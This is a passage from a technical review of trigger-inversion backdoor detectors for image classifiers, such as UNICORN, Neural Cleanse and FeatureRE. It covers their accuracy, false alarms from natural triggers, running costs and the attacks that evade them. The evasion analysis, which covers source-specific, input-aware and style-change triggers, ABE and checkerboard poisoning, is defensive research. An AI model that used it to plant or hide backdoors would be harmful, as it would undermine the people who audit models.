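By this measure the three methods are close, with UNICORN slightly behind, though they make different mistakes. Neural Cleanse misses nearly half of the backdoors, but its alarms are strong evidence because it raised none on 60 clean models. UNICORN misses fewer than a fifth, but an alarm from it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only about 2.4. If one model in a hundred were backdoored, an alarm would raise the probability from 1% to about 2.4%.

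These numbers may understate how well UNICORN detects backdoors at its best. Xu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they did not use UNICORN's default settings. They report that with the defaults, the reconstructed triggers worked on every model, including the clean ones, so UNICORN flagged every model as backdoored. They therefore adjusted the limits on the search, including setting the mask size to 0.01. If this means 1% of the transformed image, it is a tenth of the default. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, a limit that tight cut the similarity to the real trigger's activations by a third to a half.

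It is unclear why the same defaults flagged one clean ResNet18 in 20 for Wang and colleagues but all of them for Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues gave the search 500 images, 1% of the training set, while Wang and colleagues gave it 100. If UNICORN's two networks overfit a small set, a trigger found in a clean model would often fail on new images and its success rate would stay below 90%, so using more images would cause more false alarms. The two groups may also have trained their clean models differently. Neither paper scanned the same clean models with both 100 and 500 images.

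FeatureRE has the same problem as UNICORN, but its defaults failed in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues could not detect even patch backdoors with them and had to loosen them. With the looser settings, FeatureRE found 14 of 20 patch models on ResNet18, whereas it had missed none in its own paper. Both methods depend on several numerical limits, and the right values evidently differ between collections of models.

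### Triggers that nobody planted

Searches flag clean models partly because clean models contain working triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for these natural backdoors in 56 networks that other people had trained normally and posted online: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code.

For each image classifier, the researchers picked five or six target labels at random, along with a few pairs of source and target classes, and searched for a trigger of each known type. Most searches used 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type, with size measured by, for example, the number of pixels in a patch or the amount of style change from a filter. The search found 315 natural backdoors across the 56 models, with at least one in every model.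 Among existing scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65, all of them patches.

In one ordinary VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, caused the network to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues use for comparison covers 4.6% of the image. Neural Cleanse looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small, but here the natural trigger is smaller than the planted one.

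How often a natural trigger exists depends heavily on its type. For the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, these are the success rates of the best natural trigger that Tao and colleagues found, with the number of models in which it passed 90%, UNICORN's threshold:

| Type of trigger | Average success rate | Models above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 11 of 20 |
| Blend | 86.39% | 13 of 20 |
| SIG stripes | 68.65% | 0 of 20 |
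| Photo filter | 67.99% | 1 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 0 of 20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.50% | 0 of 20 |

More than half of these ordinary classifiers have a patch trigger that would satisfy the 90% rule, even though the search covered only five or six of the ten labels. UNICORN's formula can represent all of these patches, so in Wang and colleagues' detection test, either its constraints must have excluded most of them or its search must have failed to find them. Xu and colleagues' result, in which every clean model was flagged, is more consistent with the table.

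The table also suggests that a working warp is much stronger evidence of tampering than a working patch, because a warp of WaNet's strength rarely works on a clean model. The best one in the 20 classifiers succeeded 46% of the time. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the fine twisting of lines that the warp produces, which does not occur in real photographs. UNICORN's 90% rule ignores the type of trigger, but a defender can inspect $F(x)$ and take the type into account.

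Tao and colleagues also predicted, and then found, a type of natural backdoor that none of their collected attacks used. Its formula is UNICORN's definition of a trigger with $\phi$ fixed as the Fourier transform. In 20 normally trained models, they found triggers of this form that sent an average of 89.40% of all images to one label. These triggers make a small change to the spectrum, which looks like raindrops on the picture. Triggers of the kind UNICORN searches for therefore exist in models that nobody has attacked.

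Most natural triggers seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on five others trained on the same images. Most still succeeded on more than 70% of the images, compared with 10% expected by chance. This suggests that a defender could check a suspicious trigger by applying it to a clean network trained on similar data. A natural trigger should often work there too, while a yellow square that an attacker planted in one model should not. The check would fail if the planted trigger resembled a natural one.

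It is debatable whether a natural trigger is a false alarm. Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit one as easily as a planted trigger, without poisoning anything. The alarm is correct for someone deciding whether to put a classifier in a car, but wrong for someone deciding whether a supplier has sabotaged a product. The detection tests above count it as a false alarm.

### The TrojAI programme

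The largest tests of trigger inversion come from TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Teams submitted detectors, which government evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

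The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Three teams' inversion methods had these scores in the rounds on image classifiers:

| Round | Purdue and Massachusetts | SRI International | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
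| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

With an AUC of 0.91, the detector ranks about one in eleven pairs of clean and backdoored models in the wrong order, which is good but well short of certainty. The best score barely changed in the first four rounds, and scores from teams using the same general approach differed by up to 0.3, so a good result depends heavily on the details of the search.

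Reese and colleagues list inversion results for 17 rounds, and the best AUC was 0.90 or higher in 15 of them. They use the term inversion broadly, and include a detector for game-playing agents that measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to its inputs and does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. One of the two perfect scores on large language models comes from a method that reconstructs the attacker's target text, and the other from a method that looks for unusually well memorised sequences. The image rounds are therefore a better guide to how well methods like UNICORN would do.

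UNICORN has no score in the list, although TrojAI funded it and one of its developers, Ma, was on the Purdue and Massachusetts team. Reese and colleagues repeat the 95.60% figure from the UNICORN paper. For inversion methods in general, they mention polygon patches and Instagram-style filters as image triggers, but not warps or quantisation, where UNICORN's claimed advantage is largest.

The TrojAI teams also had false alarms from natural triggers, and the Purdue team developed a filter for them called Ex-Ray. Suppose a search has found a trigger that makes the model label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of inner neurons that accounts for the difference between the two classes. Swapping the activations of those neurons between a cat photograph and a dog photograph swaps the labels the model gives them. Ex-Ray then finds the smallest set that accounts for the difference between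 cat photographs with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger works by imitating ordinary dog features, and Ex-Ray discards it as natural.

Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a scanner from SRI. UNICORN has no equivalent step, and its disentanglement constraint may not filter out natural triggers.

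The TrojAI programme also gave its teams example models known to be clean or backdoored, an advantage over a defender who has downloaded a single model. SRI's topological method, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, measures the shape and colour of its reconstructed triggers and how reliably they change the label. It then trains a small classifier on these measurements to separate backdoored models from clean ones, instead of applying a fixed threshold. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

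## How much computation does the search need?

Running time also matters to a defender who wants to scan more than a few models. Wang and colleagues report one measurement for UNICORN, which took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with the ResNet18 architecture. They used a server with six Quadro RTX 6000 graphics processors (GPUs), but they don't report the time in seconds or the number of steps in a search. The running time for other models depends on the computation per step, the number of steps per label and the number of labels.

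### One step

Each search step has a forward pass, in which the networks process images, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the trainable values. Neural Cleanse needs one of each through the suspect model. If the two passes take about the same amount of computation, each step takes about as much as two forward passes.

UNICORN's equations imply more computation. In each step, a clean image passes once through $P$ and twice through $Q$, and the suspect model runs on $F(x)$ and on a second clean image $x'$. Running $g$ on the mixed activations adds almost no computation in a ResNet18. The backward pass goes through $P$, both runs of $Q$ and the model's run on $F(x)$. It can skip the model's run on $x'$, because no trainable value affects the activations from that run. The total is three model passes and six U-Net passes.

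If both methods take the same number of steps on the same images, the ratio of 2.7 means that a UNICORN step takes as long as 5.4 model passes. The U-Nets account for 2.4 of these, or 44% of the time. But the methods may take different numbers of steps. In their re-test of UNICORN, Xu, Liu and colleagues ran it for 40 epochs per label (an epoch is one pass through all the clean images) and Neural Cleanse for 100. If Wang and colleagues did the same, each UNICORN epoch took 6.75 times as long as a Neural Cleanse epoch, and the U-Nets account for 78% of the time. Smaller U-Nets would save much more time in the second case than in the first.

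The disentanglement loss adds little computation, mainly the forward pass for $x'$. Computing it took 0.36 seconds for an unspecified number of images, compared with 373 seconds for the neuron-path extraction that Wang and colleagues rejected. A search with 40 epochs for each of ten labels has at least 400 steps. Over 400 steps, extracting the paths would add about 41 hours, while computing the loss would add less than two and a half minutes.

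### From one step to one model

With one run per label, a CIFAR-10 model needs 10 runs and a model with 200 classes needs 200. Neural Cleanse also needs one run per label, so the ratio of computation between the two methods should not change much with the number of labels.

Each run may also take longer when there are more classes. With ten clean images per class, the search has 100 images for CIFAR-10 but 2,000 for a dataset with 200 classes. If every run goes through all of them in each epoch, the 10 runs on CIFAR-10 process 1,000 images per epoch in total, and the 200 runs process 400,000. For a fixed number of epochs, 20 times as many classes therefore require 400 times as much work. The search could avoid this quadratic growth by using a fixed number of steps, each on a random sample of the images.

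The search also needs more computation for larger images. A U-Net applies the same filters at every position, so its computation is proportional to the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

The number of runs increases much faster if the trigger may work on only one source class. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes $N(N-1)$ runs for $N$ classes, or 90 for CIFAR-10 and 39,800 for 200 classes. At two minutes per run, roughly what UNICORN takes for one CIFAR-10 label in the timings below, the 90 runs would take 3 hours and the 39,800 runs 55 days.

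These totals could be too high, because a run for one pair uses clean images from only one class. With ten images per class, the 90 runs on CIFAR-10 process 900 images per epoch, slightly fewer than the 1,000 in the ordinary search. The pairwise search would then need no more computation than the ordinary one, provided that ten images are enough for a run and small batches use the GPU efficiently. Both conditions are unlikely to hold. UNICORN's reconstructed patches were noticeably worse with 20 images than with 50, so the defender would probably have to collect more images of each class, which would make every run longer.

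### Measured times

The best available estimate of UNICORN's running time comes from Xu, Huang and colleagues. They report that BTI-DBF took 60 seconds on one RTX 3090 Ti GPU, with CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, and was more than 20 times faster than UNICORN. UNICORN therefore took more than 20 minutes per model, or more than two minutes per label. Every method had 2,500 clean images, which is 5% of the training set. Wang and colleagues used 100 images in their own tests, and the search might be much faster with that number.

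Xu, Liu and colleagues measured three other methods on a machine with eight GPUs, four RTX A6000 and four RTX A5000. All times are for one model:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | ImageNet (200 classes), ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 55.95 s | 134.10 s | 1,132.85 s |
| BTI-DBF | 76.90 s | – | 5,792.51 s |
| FeatureRE | 297.74 s | 6,053.62 s | over 400 hours |

These figures are the easiest to compare because one group ran all the methods on the same machine. The comparison between BAN and BTI-DBF is still inexact. BAN used 1% of the training images and BTI-DBF used 5%, so BTI-DBF processed more data in each epoch. BTI-DBF's ImageNet time also excludes pre-training, so its total time was longer.

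The 400 hours for FeatureRE is a projection. Xu, Liu and colleagues multiplied the time for one ImageNet class, which was more than two hours, by 200. The result is about 4,800 times FeatureRE's CIFAR-10 time, and the factors described above account for an increase of that size. There are 20 times as many labels, 49 times as many pixels per image and, if the search used 1% of the training images in both cases, 5.2 times as many images, which multiply to about 5,100. UNICORN has the same loop over labels and two U-Nets instead of one, so its running time probably grows in a similar way. Xu, Liu and colleagues did not run it on their larger datasets because of the computation required.

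FeatureRE took 20 times as long on DenseNet121 as on ResNet18, while BAN took only 2.4 times as long, so slower passes through the model cannot fully explain FeatureRE's increase. FeatureRE may have stopped early on the ResNet18 models and run to completion on the others. A time measured on one architecture can be a poor guide to the time on another.

A third set of times comes from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which introduces a detector called DFBScanner. They used two RTX 3090 GPUs for the trigger searches and averaged over several architectures for each dataset:

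| Dataset | Labels | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | FeatureRE per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 230.7 s | 281.6 s | 28 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 383.2 s | 380.6 s | 38 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 4,382.8 s (projected) | 2,907.5 s (projected) | 68 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | over 24 hours (projected) | 50,835 s (projected) | 254 s |

Asterisks in the original table mark the projected entries. For the two larger datasets, Yu and colleagues searched only the suspected target label but list the time for all labels. They presumably multiplied the time for one label by the number of labels, which assumes that a search takes as long on a clean label as on the target. That may not be true, since a search that stops on success should finish sooner on the target.

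The projections also take up most of the average 13,402 seconds per model that Yu and colleagues report for FeatureRE. Across their 1,410 test models, this comes to about 219 days of computing. Searching only one label made the experiment feasible, and they report that it had a negligible effect on accuracy. An ordinary defender would need another way to identify the label.

FeatureRE's time per label rises from 38 seconds on CIFAR-10 to 68 on GTSRB, although the images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels, so scaling CIFAR-10's total time by the number of labels would underestimate the time for GTSRB. For TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, the whole scan takes about 14 hours, far less than the 400 hours that Xu, Liu and colleagues projected for ImageNet. Both datasets have 200 labels, but the ImageNet images have about 12 times as many pixels.

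The three groups' figures roughly agree where they overlap. BTI-DBF took 60 seconds in one paper and 77 in another, and FeatureRE took 298 and 381 seconds on CIFAR-10. Multiplying Yu and colleagues' time for Neural Cleanse by 2.7 gives about 17 minutes for UNICORN, close to the estimate of more than 20 minutes from the BTI-DBF timings. The agreement may be partly luck, because the groups used different GPUs and settings, and the factor of 2.7 comes from a fourth set of conditions.

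At 20 minutes per model, one GPU can scan 72 ten-class models a day. That is fast enough for a company that wants to check one classifier before putting it in a product, but Yu and colleagues have in mind a model-sharing platform that must audit thousands of new and updated models. One GPU would need about two weeks to scan a thousand ten-class models, and far longer if the models had more classes.

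### Making the search cheaper

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up UNICORN but report no tests of either. One is mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This makes each step faster on suitable GPUs but does not reduce the number of runs. If it halved the time per step from the rate above, a search over 39,800 pairs would still take about a month.

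The other is the scheduler from K-arm, one of the methods compared with UNICORN. K-arm is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-arm treats each label as a slot machine. It starts a search for every label, then gives most of the remaining steps to the labels whose triggers look most promising.

Suppose the search does a tenth of a full run for each of 200 labels, then finishes the runs for only the best ten. The first stage takes as much computation as 20 full runs and the second as much as 9, for a total of 29 instead of 200. Doing a tenth of a run for every ordered pair of 200 classes would still take as much computation as 3,980 full runs.

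It is unclear how well this would work with UNICORN, because the scheduler needs an early sign of which labels are more promising. In Neural Cleanse, this can be a mask that is already small. UNICORN does not minimise its mask, so the scheduler would have to rely mainly on the loss or the success rate. These may not distinguish the backdoored label from the others, because UNICORN can also find working triggers for labels without a backdoor. The search for the backdoored label might also start slowly, for example if $P$ and $Q$ need many steps to learn a warp, and the scheduler could then drop that label too early.

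The defender could also share work between runs. The requirement that $Q(P(x))$ reproduce $x$ does not depend on the target label or the suspect model, so the defender could train $P$ and $Q$ once to reproduce clean images and start every run from the saved weights. This would shorten the early part of each run, but the networks would still have to learn a separate trigger for each label.

Removing the loop over labels saves more computation. BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues, trains one generator for the whole model. It uses 20 iterations to separate the activations and 30 to train the generator, then takes the label the model outputs most often for the generated images as the target. BAN also avoids a separate search for each label. On the 200-class ImageNet models, BTI-DBF took about an hour and a half plus pre-training and BAN took 19 minutes, while FeatureRE was projected to take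 400 hours.

BAN and BTI-DBF still take longer on larger datasets. From the CIFAR-10 models to the ImageNet models, BAN's time increased 20-fold and BTI-DBF's 75-fold, because ImageNet has more images and they are larger.

A defender who wants UNICORN's mask and pattern could use BTI-DBF to identify a suspected label, then run UNICORN on that label alone. For a CIFAR-10 model, this would take about three minutes instead of 20. None of these papers tests the combination, and it would miss every backdoor for which BTI-DBF identifies the wrong label.

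DFBScanner is faster still because it inspects only the weights of the model's last layer. It takes about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, whatever the number of labels. That time excludes loading the model, which may well take longer. It also excludes training the 160 clean and 864 backdoored models that Yu and colleagues used to choose the detector's settings. A platform that scans thousands of similar models can spread this training over all of them, but for someone checking a single model, running UNICORN for 20 minutes takes much less computation than training a thousand others.

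## Which triggers does the search still miss?

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight attacks. In each, one fixed operation makes the model give images of every class the same target label. The search assumes this kind of trigger. It also assumes that the trigger leaves the image looking much the same and that a few activations force the label. An attacker can break any of these assumptions. Other researchers have measured UNICORN's performance on some attacks that do. For the rest, its failure is inferred from how the search works.

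| Assumption | Triggers that break it | Evidence on UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern works on all images | Patterns computed anew for each image | Tested on input-aware triggers, inferred for ISSBA |
| The trigger has one target label | All-to-all, attacker-chosen and untargeted triggers | Tested on the first two, inferred for untargeted |
| The trigger works on every class | Source-specific triggers | Mostly inferred |
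| The image changes little | Strong style changes, large patches | Tested on a style change, inferred for large patches |
| A few activations force the label | Backdoors trained to hide in ordinary activations | Tested |
| The defender searches the model that will run | Backdoors that a hardware fault switches on | Inferred |

### The CatchBackdoor scores

A later revision of *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares UNICORN with the paper's own detector on a wider range of attacks than the UNICORN paper covers. The detector traces the neurons that contribute most to a prediction and increases their contribution until the same few neurons keep appearing. It then derives a change to the image from those neurons.

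They score every method by its label change rate. This is the share of images with the reconstructed trigger that the model assigns to one label, the most frequent one. If the rate is above 50%, the method counts as having detected the backdoor. These are the rates for VGG19 networks trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes:

| Attack | Topological search | UNICORN | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
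| BadNets (patch) | 86.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| LIRA | below 50% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| WaNet | 61.0% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| ABE | 52.4% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Marksman | 54.0% | 56.2% | below 50% |
| Hidden Trigger | 70.4% | below 50% | 73.8% |

LIRA trains the classifier together with a network that generates the trigger. ABE (adversarial backdoor embedding) trains the classifier so that triggered and clean images produce similar activations. Marksman lets the attacker pick a target label for each input. Hidden Trigger poisons the training data with correctly labelled images whose activations match those of images with a patch.

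UNICORN detects five of the six backdoors at the 50% threshold. It detects none under its own rule, which requires a success rate above 90%, because the highest score, for the patch, is exactly 90%. The label change rate is not quite the same measure as ASR-Inv, but the two agree whenever the most frequent label is the target. The WaNet score is also much lower than in the UNICORN paper, where the reconstructed warps worked on at least 94.6% of images in three 200-class ImageNet networks.

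The 50% threshold suits CatchBackdoor, whose rates on clean models stayed below it, but not UNICORN, which with its default settings flagged every clean model that Xu and colleagues tested. Jin and colleagues also took each method's settings from its own paper, and their comparison tables cover only backdoored models. A UNICORN score of 56% or 59% is therefore weak evidence that the search found the attacker's trigger. On CIFAR-10, searches that had found something else still scored 60% to 70%, though the comparison is rough because a wrong trigger may well score lower with 200 classes.

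### A pattern for each image

UNICORN uses the same mask and pattern for every image, whereas an input-aware attack computes a new pattern for each one. UNICORN can represent such a trigger only if $Q$ computes the pattern from the image, so the search has to learn the attacker's generator or another one that works.

The attacker can train the generator on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, while UNICORN uses 100 by default. UNICORN doesn't need to copy the generator exactly, because any function that sets off the backdoor will do. But fewer functions qualify because the attacker trains the classifier so that a pattern that works on one image fails on another.

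In the re-test by Xu and colleagues, UNICORN flagged most of the input-aware models, so the search does not miss this family completely. However, it also flagged a third of the clean models.

Wang and colleagues did not test UNICORN on ISSBA, an attack whose noise pattern differs from image to image, although they took their 200-class subset of ImageNet from the paper that introduced it. UNICORN might do as well on ISSBA as FeatureRE did in its small test, since UNICORN's two U-Nets can represent everything that FeatureRE's single one can.

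Abbasi and colleagues judge that classical reverse-engineering tools work on reusable patches but struggle with input-aware and sample-specific triggers. Their judgment fits Neural Cleanse better than it fits UNICORN.

A trigger can also vary without depending on the image. In the Dynamic Backdoor attack, the pattern and its position change from one use to the next, and each version works on any image. On seven networks with this backdoor, UNICORN's label change rates ranged from 72.4% to 87.6% and averaged 79.3%, while Neural Cleanse averaged 77.6%. The learned transformation adds almost nothing here, probably because a search only needs to find one of the many fixed patches that work.

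### More than one target label

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists three common aims for a backdoor. An all-to-one attack sends every triggered image to a single label, an all-to-all attack gives each class its own wrong label, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. UNICORN searches for all-to-one backdoors.

In the usual all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted label to the next one, so images of class 4 get label 5 and images of class 5 get label 6. Suppose a defender has ten images of each of ten classes, and the search for label 5 finds the attacker's exact trigger. Only the ten images of class 4 get label 5, so the success rate is 10%, the loss is high, and gradient descent moves away from the trigger.

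The disentanglement constraint also makes all-to-all backdoors harder to find. In these backdoors, the label depends on what the picture shows, and the constraint replaces that information with activations from a random image.

Xu and colleagues point out that earlier work on inversion usually considers only all-to-one attacks. They tried FeatureRE's repair on three all-to-all backdoors, giving it label 0 as the target because it expects only one. The repair lowered the average attack success rate only from 89.05% to 89.01%, while ordinary retraining on clean images lowered it to 7.78%. UNICORN also searches for a single target label and uses a similar constraint, so it seems likely to fail in the same way.

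The CatchBackdoor scores point in the other direction. Against all-to-all versions of four attacks, Jin and colleagues report these label change rates for UNICORN:

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, ten animal classes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| Hidden Trigger | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| SIG | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| ABE | 59.6% | 58.2% |

In an all-to-all backdoor, the attacker's trigger moves each class to a different label, so it cannot send 88.6% of a balanced set of images to one label. Either the researchers scored each source class separately, or the search found some other trigger. In either case, the result would not show that UNICORN, run as published, recovers an all-to-all backdoor.

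A defender could run the search on one source class at a time, but the second image in the disentanglement loss would also have to come from that class. Otherwise, the constraint would still reject the true trigger.

In Marksman, the attacker chooses the target label when applying the trigger, so every label has a trigger that works on images of all classes. This defeats methods that look for one unusual label, such as Neural Cleanse. UNICORN should in principle detect Marksman, because it doesn't compare labels and would flag the model if any one search passed 90%.

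In the TinyImageNet test, UNICORN scored 56.2%, two points more than the topological search, which can only represent a fixed pixel pattern. UNICORN more likely struggles because Marksman computes its triggers from the image, as the input-aware attack does, than because Marksman has several targets. Jin and colleagues suggest that their own method failed because several targets create several sets of critical neurons, but UNICORN searches for each label separately. Nobody has separated the effect of several targets from that of image-dependent triggers by comparing a Marksman model with one that has a similar generator and a single target.

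UNICORN's loss requires a target label, which an untargeted trigger doesn't have. The defender could instead optimize for any wrong answer, but that is much easier to achieve, and ordinary adversarial perturbations would achieve it even on clean models.

### Triggers for certain classes only

A source-specific trigger works only on images of the classes the attacker chose. For example, a sticker might make a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on any other sign.

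Suppose there are ten classes with ten images each, and a trigger turns class 1 into class 0. Applying the exact trigger to all the images gives label 0 a success rate of 20%, from the ten images of class 1 and the ten that already belong to class 0. UNICORN would therefore judge the model clean even if its search found the attacker's exact trigger, because the 90% rule counts images that the attacker never meant to affect.

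The activations are also a problem. If an attack spares other classes, the network must combine evidence of the trigger with evidence of the source class. The trigger's activations alone therefore don't force the label, and mixing them with a random image's activations usually breaks the backdoor.

The search's failure on source-specific triggers is mostly inferred, though there is some indirect evidence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Checkerboard* that researchers have mainly studied Hidden Trigger and a related attack, Sleeper Agent, in source-specific settings. In the TinyImageNet test, Hidden Trigger was the only attack on which UNICORN scored below 50%. On Sleeper Agent, UNICORN scored between 60.0% and 76.0% on six smaller-scale networks. If Jin and colleagues kept the usual set-up, these are tests of source-specific triggers. But the pattern is not consistent, because UNICORN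 scored 72.2% on Hidden Trigger with a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10.

The remedy is again to search pairs of source and target classes, which takes the amount of computation worked out above for 10 and 200 classes. A defender who cares about only one misclassification, such as stop signs classified as speed limit signs, could search that pair alone.

### Strong changes and large patches

Wang and colleagues assume that a triggered image looks like the original to a person. That is reasonable for poisoned training images that someone may inspect. But often nobody looks at the images a model receives once it is in use, so the attacker may not mind an obvious trigger.

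UNICORN enforces the assumption with a limit on SSIM, which must stay above 0.85. The standard version of SSIM slides a small window over both images. In each window it multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for how the pixels vary:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is about 58.5 for values from 0 to 255. The calculations below are original and use only this term.

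If a trigger halves the contrast within each window and keeps the average brightness, $\sigma_y$ is half of $\sigma_x$, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is half of $\sigma_x^2$. The SSIM term is then about $1/1.25 = 0.8$ in a strongly textured window, and it is below 0.85 wherever the standard deviation is more than about 12 levels. A photograph with half its contrast looks dull but is still recognisable. On a textured image, though, this trigger breaks UNICORN's limit, so the search pushes $F(x)$ back towards $x$ with a penalty weighted ten times as heavily as the classification loss.

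The best evidence on strong changes concerns DFST, the deep feature space trojan. Its attacker trains a CycleGAN, an image-translation network, along with the victim model and uses it to restyle the whole picture. UNICORN's label change rates were 63.2% and 57.2% on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 51.4% and 55.8% on two networks trained on the ten animal classes, for an average of 56.9%. Neural Cleanse stayed below 50% on all four networks. The topological search did almost as well as UNICORN, averaging 56.3%, even though it cannot represent a change of style and UNICORN can.

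The SSIM limit is a plausible cause, but CatchBackdoor's search has no such limit and still averaged only 58.4% on the same networks, so DFST may be hard to reconstruct with or without one. Running UNICORN on a DFST model with a looser limit would help show which explanation is right, although looser limits gave worse reconstructions of other triggers.

There is no measurement of UNICORN on large patches. The largest patch in its paper is 9 by 9 pixels, just below the size at which the 10% mask limit would start to matter if $\phi$ were the identity.

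The SSIM limit starts to constrain the search at about the same point. A plain patch over a textured area scores near 0 because the patched window has no variation. If the rest of the image scores 1, the average drops below 0.85 once the patch covers more than 15% of the image, a square of about 12 by 12 pixels. A patch over a flat area scores higher, so the exact size depends on the image.

Jin and colleagues varied the patch size for other methods, but not for UNICORN, using AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse dropped below 50% at 10 by 10 pixels and K-arm at 18 by 18. CatchBackdoor still had 70.2% at 22 by 22, where the patch covers 47% of the image. UNICORN might do better than its limits suggest, since a network often responds to part of its trigger. But Neural Cleanse and K-arm could also have recovered just part of the patch, and their low scores are a reason to doubt this.

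### Activations that look ordinary

The UNICORN paper doesn't report a test like FeatureRE's on a backdoor trained to mix with ordinary features, but ABE is an attack of this kind.

UNICORN's label change rate on ABE was below 90% on every network. It was 81.2% and 79.8% on two small networks for handwritten digits, 79.8% on AlexNet with CIFAR-10, 68.4% on VGG19 with the animal classes, and 58.6% on VGG19 with TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse, which searches pixels, scored below 50% on ABE with all seven networks in the main comparison, so UNICORN still finds something that a pixel search does not.

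Adap-Blend and SSDT are two newer attacks with the same aim. Adap-Blend cuts its trigger image into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each poisoned training image, then uses the whole trigger when the model runs. The partial triggers vary so much that the poisoned images don't form a distinct group in the feature layer. SSDT combines a source-specific trigger with a pattern that changes from image to image, which breaks three of the assumptions in the table.

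Xu and colleagues included UNICORN in a test on such attacks with ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. They state that BAN resists the attacks while the other methods fail, which they attribute to SSDT's activations being close to those of clean images. The claim that the other methods fail is too broad, because Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 models with the first attack in their own results, though it flagged none of the SSDT models.

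This difference makes sense because Adap-Blend mainly hides the poisoned training images from someone who searches the training data for clusters. A trigger search doesn't use those images. It needs only a pattern that sets off the backdoor, and the complete trigger, which is stronger than any version used in training, does so reliably. The disentanglement constraint can also hold when the clusters overlap, because it requires only that a few activations can force the label, not that they separate triggered images from clean ones. SSDT is harder for UNICORN, if only because the true trigger doesn't affect images from most classes.

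### Few poisoned images and faint patterns

An attacker who poisons fewer images might plant a backdoor that is harder to find. Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set for their patch, blend, stripe and filter attacks. Jin and colleagues tried 5% and 1% with VGG16 on the animal classes, and UNICORN's label change rates barely moved:

| Attack | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
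| Hidden Trigger | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| SIG | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| ABE | 73.0% | 75.8% |

Bullseye Polytope also leaves the training labels correct. A fifth attack, presumably BadNets, scored 54.6% at the higher poisoning rate and 78.6% at the lower one. Poisoning fewer images should not make a backdoor easier to find, so the 24-point difference is probably noise, and differences of a few points in these tables mean little.

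*Checkerboard* uses a much lower poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues make every pixel slightly brighter or darker in a chessboard pattern and leave the labels correct. With a strength of 10 levels out of 255, poisoning 20 images in the CIFAR-10 training set (0.04% of the set, or 0.4% of the target class) gave an attack success rate of 95.72%. Barni and colleagues' stripes, which also leave the labels correct, needed a far larger share of poisoned images in their digit tests.

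Choosing the pattern required no training images or optimisation. A trigger should stand out from the natural variation between pictures, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. Among patterns of a given strength that are the same in all three colour channels, a checkerboard departs most from this tendency, because every pixel differs from its four neighbours.

Yang and colleagues tested 7 defences, and 12 more in an appendix, and report that none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy. Removing a backdoor is a different task from reconstructing its trigger, so these results don't show how well UNICORN would do.

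UNICORN's formula suits a checkerboard pattern well. On a 32 by 32 image, the checkerboard is a single wave, the finest the pixel grid can hold. If $\phi$ is the Fourier transform, the mask needs one entry per colour channel, or 3 of 3,072. Overwriting these entries also removes whatever the clean image had there, which is usually very little.

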